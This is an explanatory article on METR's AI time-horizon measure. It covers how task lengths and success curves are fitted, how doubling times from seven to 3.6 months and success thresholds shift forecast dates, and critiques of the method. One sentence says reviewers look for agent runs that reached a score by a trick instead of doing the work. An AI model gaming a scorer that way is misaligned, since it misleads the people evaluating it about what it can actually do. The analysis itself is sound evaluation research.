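# How success-rate thresholds shift dates read off AI task-horizon trends

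## What a time horizon is and how a date is read from the trend

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a command line, and works through a task in many steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The horizons of the best agents have grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019, so forecasters extend the trend to put dates on AI scenarios. They take a task that an AI system must complete for the scenario to happen, estimate how long it would take a person, and find the date when the trend reaches that length.

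That date depends on the success rate. One of METR's tasks is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a Python program that tests trades on past data, which takes a person about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50 percent success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released that February. Horizons were doubling every 212 days. Three doublings after the model's release, in late November 2026, the horizon would be just under eight hours. At an 80 percent success rate, the same model's horizon was about 15 minutes, with almost the same doubling time. It would then take five doublings to reach eight hours, which puts the date in January 2028, fourteen months later.

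### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts by timing people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. For most of the longer tasks, it also pays bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For the first version, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timing.

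METR measures a task's length in human time, which is how long the task takes a skilled person who has never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Anyone who wants to date a scenario step therefore has to state its length in a newcomer's hours, and a job that takes an insider a morning may count as several days.

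Agents then attempt each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's later practice. A program scores each run, and METR counts the run as a success if the score reaches human performance and as a failure otherwise. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got its score by a trick instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results, giving the probability of success at each task length (the curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time). This probability is high for tasks of a few seconds and falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it tests new models, defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses a given success rate. That rate is the success threshold. Because the curve slopes downward, a higher threshold always gives a shorter horizon.

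The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading agents against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the points lie close to a straight line, so the growth is roughly exponential. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, the time it takes for the best agents' horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues also fitted linear and hyperbolic curves to the models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better.

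The doubling time is the most reliable number in the trend. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every agent's horizon together but barely changes the slope of the line. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that let the human times vary within their uncertainty instead of treating them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

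### From the trend line to a date

To read a date, one counts the doublings between the latest horizon and the target length and multiplies by the doubling time. As a formula:

date = release date of the agent + doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ horizon)

METR counts one working month as 167 hours, which is about 170 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes, or 7.4 doublings. At 212 days each, the doublings take 4.3 years, which gives a date of June 2029. Kwa and colleagues included the trend's uncertainty in their extrapolation and gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031 for tasks of the same length. Starting from the long-run trend line instead of from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a somewhat later date, because the model lay above the line.

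Because the date depends on the logarithms of the horizon and the target's human time, an error of a factor of two in either estimate moves the date by one doubling time, however distant the target. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings still to come. For the one-month task in 2025, using a doubling time of four months instead of seven would have brought the date forward by about 22 months, three times the effect of a horizon wrong by a factor of two.

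The method also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the one before. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Outside the flat range, the curve was close to the straight line the method needs. Today's leading agents have horizons far beyond 30 minutes, so counting doublings from there is safer than it was in 2023. But the horizons of agents in 2023 and 2024 passed through the flat range, which may account for part of the fast growth measured over those years.

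### The doubling time, from seven months to 3.6

METR has published three main estimates, each using a different version of its task suite, the set of tasks it gives to both people and agents.

The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and security tasks that take people from a minute to around 30 hours. Another 7 were eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. The remaining 66 were single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these so that it could measure models as old as GPT-2, which can't do longer tasks. The doubling time on this suite was 212 days, about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days. It is now of historical interest, though many published forecasts still rely on it.

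In January 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 from HCAST, removed 15 that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. The usual figure from this version is about four months: 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. It is tempting to read the fall from seven months to four as a near-doubling of the speed of progress, but the two figures cover different years. By January METR had doubling times for both suites over matching periods:

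| Models released | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days, with the oldest models carried over from the first suite |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

Leaving out models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165 on the same tasks. The further drop to 131 days came with the new task suite, on which the GPT-4 models of 2023 scored lower and GPT-5 scored higher than on the old one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty. Growth looks faster in recent years on either suite, but how much faster depends on the starting date. A forecaster who uses a doubling time of four months is assuming that the years before 2023 are a poor guide to future growth.

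The shorter doubling time has been more accurate so far. For the eight-hour task at the start, a doubling time of 212 days gives a 50 percent date of November 2026, while 131 days gives March 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours.

The same reading showed the weakness of the January suite. The reading's 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings, so a date read from that one agent could be off by many months either way. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. The January version raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only 5 of the 31, and METR had estimated the rest. The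 fit needs tasks long enough that the agent often fails them. Once an agent completes nearly everything in the suite, its measured horizon depends on a few long tasks with estimated lengths. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it had.

METR published its next version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has tasks with estimated human times far beyond those of the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling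 time of roughly 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the January interval of 107 to 161 days, so the step from four months to 3.6 is weak evidence of further acceleration. The 3.6-month figure is still the one to use for dating, because it comes from the suite with the longest tasks. If a working week means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, a model that reaches it is two doublings away from the one-month task. The trend reaches that task a little over seven months after the model's release, in 2027. The March 2025 figures gave a date of June 2029 for the same task.

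### What the hours do and do not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can run on its own, but an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person, partly because it writes in one go what a programmer builds up by trial and error. A long task, in METR's sense, is one that people can't easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair uncovers the next fault. METR therefore counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out.

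The tasks behind a horizon come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but people also read it as if it held for all work of that length. In a note for METR written nine months after the paper, one of its main authors reported that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. That gap is five to seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would trail software by roughly two years if it improves at the same rate. The author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

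Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 signs of messiness, such as a novel situation or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional sign lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness appears to delay the dates without slowing the trend, at least over the range METR could test.

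The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, links the difference to training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to a choice such as which research direction to pursue. Even if a scenario step that depends on such a choice takes a person exactly one week, the trend line's date for one-week tasks would be too early for it.

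## Fitting success rate against the logarithm of human time

METR fits a curve to each agent's results and reads the agent's horizons off it. The curve has two parameters. The 50 percent horizon sets its position on the scale of task lengths, and the slope sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The slope therefore determines how much shorter the 80 percent horizon is than the 50 percent horizon.

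### The equation

The equation uses log-odds in place of the success rate itself. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are zero at a success rate of 50 percent, positive above it and negative below. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of h and a task with a human time of t, the success rate p follows from

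ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = slope × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The difference in brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When the task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the slope.

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line fitted to them never gives an impossible success rate. Converted back to success rates, the line becomes an S-shaped curve called the logistic. A straight line fitted directly to success rates would eventually exceed 100 percent for short tasks and fall below zero for long ones.

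The approach comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. Exam designers usually estimate the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the answers alone. Kwa and colleagues used the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and estimated only the agents' ability, so METR can state that ability in hours.

A logarithmic scale suits the wide range of task lengths, which run from one second to about 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. On an ordinary scale, going from one minute to two would count the same as going from 600 minutes to 601. The main reason for using the logarithm, though, is that it fits the results. When Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models, it fell by about 7 percentage points with every doubling of human time, and the correlation between success and the logarithm of human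 time was 0.91. A METR researcher, commenting on a critique of the method, suggested an explanation for this fit, which is that people build a harder task out of several easier ones, as a grocery trip consists of driving there, shopping and driving back. If each step up in complexity multiplies the time, complexity grows with the logarithm of time.

The relationship doesn't hold everywhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same equation to benchmarks from other fields, including questions about videos, where it used video length in place of human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of the questions on videos under two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that shallow slope gives a 50 percent horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far outside the data, and METR concluded that a horizon may not be a suitable measure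 there. When the slope is close to zero, length barely predicts difficulty, and a small error in the success rates changes the horizon a lot.

### A worked example

On METR's software tasks the slope averages roughly 0.6 per doubling. For an agent with that slope and a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes, the equation gives these success rates:

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Log-odds | Success rate |
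|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 4 shorter | +2.4 | 92% |
| 7.5 minutes | 3 shorter | +1.8 | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 2 shorter | +1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 shorter | +0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 longer | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 longer | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 longer | −1.8 | 14% |
| 16 hours | 4 longer | −2.4 | 8% |

In the four-hour row, the task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.2. The odds are then e^−1.2, or 0.30 to 1, which gives a success rate of 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or 23 percent.

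This agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It completes about six in seven of the tasks that take a person under eight minutes and about one in seven of those that take a full working day. With the same 50 percent horizon but a slope twice as steep, it would complete 92 percent of the 15-minute tasks and 8 percent of the four-hour ones.

### Two units for the slope

METR's publications give the slope in two units, usually without naming them. One is the change in log-odds per doubling of human time, as in the table. The other is the change in log-odds per natural-log unit, which is an increase in human time by a factor of e (about 2.72). Dividing the first by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the second, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling is about 0.87 per natural-log unit.

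The notation sometimes shows which unit a slope is in. Drew Nguyen and Fithian write log₂, so their slopes are per doubling. Where a source writes only "log", the surrounding formulas usually show the unit. METR's comparison of domains equates a slope of 0.25 with odds that change by a factor of 1.28 per doubling. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, that slope is per doubling; if it were in natural-log units, the factor would be 2^0.25, or 1.19. Alexander Barry's research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), gives the 80 percent horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/slope), which is correct only for a slope in natural-log units.

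Someone who mixes up the two and puts 0.6 into Barry's formula instead of 0.87 gets an 80 percent horizon one tenth as long as the 50 percent horizon, when it should be one fifth. This halves the 80 percent horizon, so every 80 percent date moves later by one doubling time.

When a source gives no formula, readers can work out the units of its slope from a published pair of horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent are almost two doublings apart. The log-odds rise from 0 at 50 percent to ln 4, or 1.39, at 80 percent, so the slope is about 0.70 per doubling or 1.01 per natural-log unit. A source that reports a slope near 1 for this model is therefore using natural-log units. All slopes below are per doubling.

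### How METR fits the curve

The fit uses only passes and failures, so METR has to choose a cut-off for tasks scored on a scale, such as how far the agent reduced a model's error. For the RE-Bench research problems, the cut-off is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours, and an agent that gets most of the way to that score still fails. When Kwa and colleagues counted partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated its ability, because on most tasks getting half the score is easier than matching a human result half the time.

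METR then weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, a group of similar tasks such as crosswords of different sizes. The January 2026 suite has about 80 families of up to 20 tasks each. An agent that can do one crossword can probably do the next, so 20 crosswords carry much less information than 20 unrelated tasks. Under this weighting, a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

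With the weights in place, METR looks for the horizon and slope that make the agent's results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair, the equation gives a success rate p for every task. The fit compares it with S, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and adds up over all tasks

weight × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

The fit selects the pair of parameters with the highest total. The less expected a result is under the curve, the more it lowers that total. A failure on a task where the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success adds ln 0.5, or −0.7, while a failure where the curve gives a 99.9 percent chance adds ln 0.001, or −6.9, about ten times as much. METR fits each agent's curve separately, so one agent's results don't affect another's curve.

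METR calculates the 95 percent interval with a bootstrap, which estimates how much the horizon could vary with the choice of tasks. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the horizons. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual interval at a factor of about two in each direction. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

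ErnestScribbler let human times vary as well, which made the intervals 14 percent wider, a small increase compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### What flattens the curve

Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, but the logistic curve predicts almost no such failures. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should fail a one-minute task about once in 300 attempts. If it actually fails once in ten, the fit can reduce the large penalty for those failures only by making the curve flatter. At a slope of 0.4, the predicted failure rate on the same task is one in 46. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore change the predicted success rate on tasks that take days.

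Barry demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer at the time, by changing its results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled.

A better record can produce a shorter horizon because of how long the tasks are relative to that horizon. Nearly all the tasks in the suite were shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon, so the fit had to extend the curve beyond most of its data to find the 50 percent point. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of four-hour tasks. Its curve falls to 50 percent at 10.6 hours if the slope is 0.6 and at 17.4 hours if the slope is 0.4. For a weak agent, a flatter curve shortens the 50 percent horizon, because most of the tasks are longer than that horizon. Barry found that the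 change to the short tasks substantially shortened the horizon only for Opus 4.6.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit flattened every curve slightly by subtracting a penalty, the square of the slope, from ten times the sum above. Statisticians often add such a term, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme. There was little reason to pull slopes toward zero here, since a slope of zero would mean that task length has no effect on difficulty. The penalty had lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong agents, shortened those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80 percent horizons. Correcting it cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, which is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at a doubling time of 131 days. METR's code still includes the penalty but now multiplies the sum by 100,000 instead of ten, so the penalty has no practical effect.

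Errors in human times flatten the curve too. If METR overestimates some tasks' lengths and underestimates others', some easy tasks are counted as long and some hard ones as short, so success appears to depend less on length than it does. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of METR's estimates for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are probably overestimates on average, because extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

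The far end of the curve is poorly constrained because there are few long tasks. Barry refitted the curves without the 15 percent of tasks that METR has made public. Most 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the refit excluded the RE-Bench problems, which are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of its runs, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry judged the scores to be genuine. At a doubling time of 131 days, leaving out the public tasks moves a date read from Opus 4.6 alone by about three months.

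A forecaster can spot most of these problems by plotting an agent's observed success rates, grouped by task length, over the fitted curve. Failures on easy tasks appear as points below the curve at the left. Kwa and colleagues also saw a jump at one minute, where their single-step tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin, with few tasks of any kind between 15 seconds and four minutes. When the data constrain the curve poorly at long task lengths, the interval around the horizon estimate is wide, especially above the estimate. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper limit was more than four times the estimate.

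### Which curve predicts best

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's fit, most of them designed to be less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for an occasional failure on any task. Another replaced the logistic with the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent much more slowly. Two minimized squared errors, which penalizes a failure far less than METR's fit does when the predicted success rate is near 100 percent. One used the Weibull curve from survival analysis, and four assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape. The simplest kept the logistic but gave all agents the same slope, so they differed only in their horizons.

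For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50 percent horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were below METR's figure. The differences were larger at 80 percent. Estimates for other models varied less, and the results were generally within METR's intervals.

Barry compared the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. For each agent and task family, Barry removed that agent's attempts on the family, fitted the curves to the remaining results, and predicted the missing ones. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because a near-copy of the missing task often remains in the data. The shared slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. METR's standard logistic, the Weibull curve and one of the free-form methods had similar, worse scores.

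METR's method pulls each agent's slope toward zero. Barry originally set out to pull the slopes toward their average instead, which seemed easier to justify. Predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, and at the limit all agents share one slope. The predictions probably improved because 230 tasks are too few to measure each agent's slope well, so the differences between the estimated slopes are largely noise.

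One weakness of the design was that it removed only the tested agent's attempts, so the shared slope could still draw on other agents' results for the same family, while the separate curves could not. Nguyen and Fithian fixed this in October 2026 by dividing the families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four, so that the fit included no agent's results on the tested families. They used four scores, two for the whole curve and two for the accuracy of the horizons at 50 and 80 percent, and combined each with three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 resulting measures, all except the score for the 50 percent horizon with all tasks weighted equally.

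Nguyen and Fithian's own models, which kept the shared slope and added the shared bend between 2 and 30 minutes, did better still. Barry had tried flexible curves without success, which they think was probably because each agent had its own curve. Most of their models' improvement was for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the curves with and without the bend nearly coincide, so a forecaster who starts from a current model loses little by using the plain logistic with a shared slope.

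Horizon estimates are also less sensitive to errors in human times when models share a slope. Barry estimated the effect of these errors by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50 percent horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, when the model had its own slope, and by 6 percent, to 7 hours 51 minutes, with the shared slope. The two estimates differed by several hours before the correction and by 13 minutes after it. The correction is rough, because adding a realistic amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

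If newer agents lose less of their success rate with each doubling of human time than older ones did, a shared slope hides the change and forces the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons to be the same for every agent. METR found slopes consistent across weak and strong models on its software tasks, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the slope became flatter as models approached the top score. As of May 2026, METR was still fitting a separate slope for each agent on its results page, so its published 80 percent horizons contain the noise that Barry's comparison showed.

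### The objection about the middle of the curve

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the best agents' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. Its main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60 percent of the tasks of one to two hours but had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled its fitted curve below the observed success rates for shorter tasks. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on such material for safety reasons. shash42 also argued that, because the topics of the tasks are public, a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally.

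The post then suggested that the exponential trend might be an artifact of the logistic curve. It assumed a constant slope of 0.7, used only each model's overall accuracy, and recovered the same trend.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, responded by fitting straight lines instead of logistic curves. Some fitted badly, but the horizons still grew exponentially. The employee explained that the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate, so any curve would show exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of nearby length and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then moved toward the view that the choice of curve doesn't affect the trend.

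The result of the experiment with overall accuracy follows from the shared slope. With a fixed slope, the most likely horizon depends only on the agent's weighted total of successes. An agent that failed the short tasks and passed the long ones would get the same horizon as one that did the reverse with the same weighted total, which was the complaint in the post. This would matter if agents differed much in how their success falls with length. The cross-validation suggests that they don't, or at least that 230 tasks are too few to measure the differences.

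The small number of tasks is a valid concern. One of the original paper's authors replied that the number and distribution of tasks belonged near the top of any list of reasons people overrate the measure, and Barry likewise ranked the choice of tasks above any choice of curve as a source of uncertainty. The trend line averages over many agents, so an unlucky band of six tasks distorts it less than it distorts any single reading. The line is therefore the safer starting point for a date, unless the newest agent's own interval excludes it.

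## What a success rate says about a single task

An agent with an 80 percent horizon of one hour succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at one-hour tasks. That could mean it succeeds in four of every five attempts at each task, or it always completes four tasks in five and never completes the fifth. The difference matters for a scenario step because the step is a single task. If success varies mainly from one attempt to the next, an agent that fails the step will probably succeed if it tries again. If success varies mainly from task to task, the step is probably too hard for that agent, and the scenario is delayed until a better one is available.

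Family weights aside, METR's fit gives the same horizon whether an agent succeeds in four of five runs on each of five equally long tasks, or always completes four of the tasks and never completes the fifth. The fit predicts the same success rate for all tasks of one length, so only their average result affects the horizon. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing repeated runs of the same task.

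### Repeated runs of the same task

A 50 percent success rate could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half. METR says the truth is "somewhere in between" and gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, six runs would all have the same result on only one task in 32.

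If GPT-5 has a 50 percent chance of success on every run of the tasks with varying results, we can use these shares to calculate how well one run predicts the next. On its first run at a task from this range, GPT-5 has a 50 percent chance of success. Its chance on a second run at the same task is 83 percent if the first run succeeded and 17 percent if it failed.

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across METR's whole suite. They grouped the runs by model and task, and in 83 percent of the groups every run had the same result. They would have expected about 60 percent if runs were independent and success rates depended only on task length. The expected figure is itself high because many tasks are so short or so long for a given model that the curve predicts near-certain success or failure.

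The extra agreement between runs arises because human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent, not because one run influences another. In the fuller of their two models, Nguyen and Fithian split what is left out into a difficulty that all agents share and how well a given agent suits a given task. The remaining variation is luck within each run. Since repeated runs mostly carry the same information, their model gives each run less weight when an agent has many runs on one task.

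Agents on other benchmarks differ widely in how reliably they get the same result when they repeat a task, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls outcome consistency. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra on operating a computer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on operations research problems.

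| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, computer use | 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet, mixed results | 5 | 12 | 12 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy problems | 3 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, medium problems | 3 | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard problems | 3 | 1 | 10 | 23 |

Astra's results depended almost entirely on the task. Its overall success rate was 87 percent, and it succeeded in all five runs on 42 of the 50 tasks. If every task had had the same 87 percent chance of success, it would have done so on only about 25. For Sonnet, differences between tasks accounted for 78 percent of the variance in scores. DeepSeek's results on the hard problems look much more like luck, since it solved 11 of them at least once but only one in all three runs.

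How often results vary between runs of the same task depends on the agent as well as the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* compared several models on the same 50 tasks and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18 percent for an OpenAI model to 46 percent for Sonnet. A forecaster therefore can't assume that GPT-5's thirds hold for a newer agent, and needs repeated runs of that agent to judge how much a second attempt would help.

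### Typical and marginal success

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80 percent success at one hour" can mean two things. The typical success rate is how often the agent succeeds on a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal success rate is its chance of succeeding on a one-hour task picked at random, averaged over easy and hard tasks. The two rates would be equal if outcomes varied only because of luck within runs.

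Three tasks of the same length might differ in difficulty. Compared with a task of average difficulty, an agent's odds of success might be eight times as high on an easier task and one-eighth as high on a harder one.

| Task | When the average task is at 50% | When the average task is at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 89% | 97% |
| Average | 50% | 80% |
| Harder | 11% | 33% |
| Mean of the three | 50% | 70% |

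When the success rate on the average task is 50 percent, the rate is 39 points higher on the easier task and 39 points lower on the harder one, so the typical and marginal rates are equal. When the rate on the average task is 80 percent, the odds of success are 4 to 1. The odds on the harder task are then 1 to 2, or 33 percent, which is 47 points lower. The rate on the easier task is only 17 points higher, and could be at most 20 points higher because it can't exceed 100 percent. The typical rate is still 80 percent, but the marginal rate is 70 percent.

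The marginal rate reaches 80 percent only when tasks are short enough that the agent completes a task of average difficulty about 90 percent of the time. The marginal 80 percent horizon is therefore shorter than the typical one, and the gap grows with the spread in difficulty. The two 50 percent horizons stay equal as long as difficulty is distributed symmetrically around the average.

When a forecaster knows only the length of a scenario step, the marginal rate is the right one, because the step could turn out to be easy or hard. Nguyen and Fithian also define the time horizon in terms of the marginal rate.

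### The claim of a tenfold error

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, February 2026), a statistical reanalysis, concluded that METR's 80 percent horizons were about ten times too long. Moss fitted a model in which length predicts a task's average difficulty, but individual tasks can be harder or easier than that average. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a hard ten-minute task could be as difficult as an average 47-minute one.

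Moss then computed 80 percent horizons under both definitions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. For the best models, the marginal horizon was around six minutes. Moss found this rather short compared with everyday experience of the models but believable, because agents often miss some context or intention on their first try. Moss assumed that METR's horizons were typical ones, and that they therefore overstated what agents could do on a random task, because METR doesn't model differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

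Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, replied under Moss's post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. The fit at one hour uses all runs on all tasks of that length. In the example above, METR would fit its curve to the 70 percent average, not to the 80 percent on the middle task. METR never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so it cannot compute a typical horizon.

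Barry agreed with Kwa that differences in task difficulty flatten METR's fitted curve, which already shortens the 80 percent horizon. A separate averaging step is needed only in a model like Moss's, which first estimates how far each task departs from the average difficulty for its length.

Moss conceded that calling METR's method typical was wrong, and admitted to not having really checked how METR obtained its 80 percent figures. But Moss didn't accept that the figures were marginal, because METR never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks, and suggested that they matched neither definition. The title and summary of the updated post still include the tenfold claim.

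Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument, because METR's fit uses only the average result at each length. But this doesn't explain why Moss's marginal horizons were so short. For the newest model in the analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read off a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Kwa was unsure why the marginal figure was so low.

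The spread in difficulty that Moss reported is too small to explain a 22-fold gap. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, 80 percent of tasks are at most 0.84 standard deviations harder than average. Each standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 4.7 in task length, so 0.84 standard deviations correspond to a factor of 3.7. An agent whose result on every task was certain would therefore have a marginal 80 percent horizon 3.7 times shorter than its typical one, and luck within runs makes the gap smaller.

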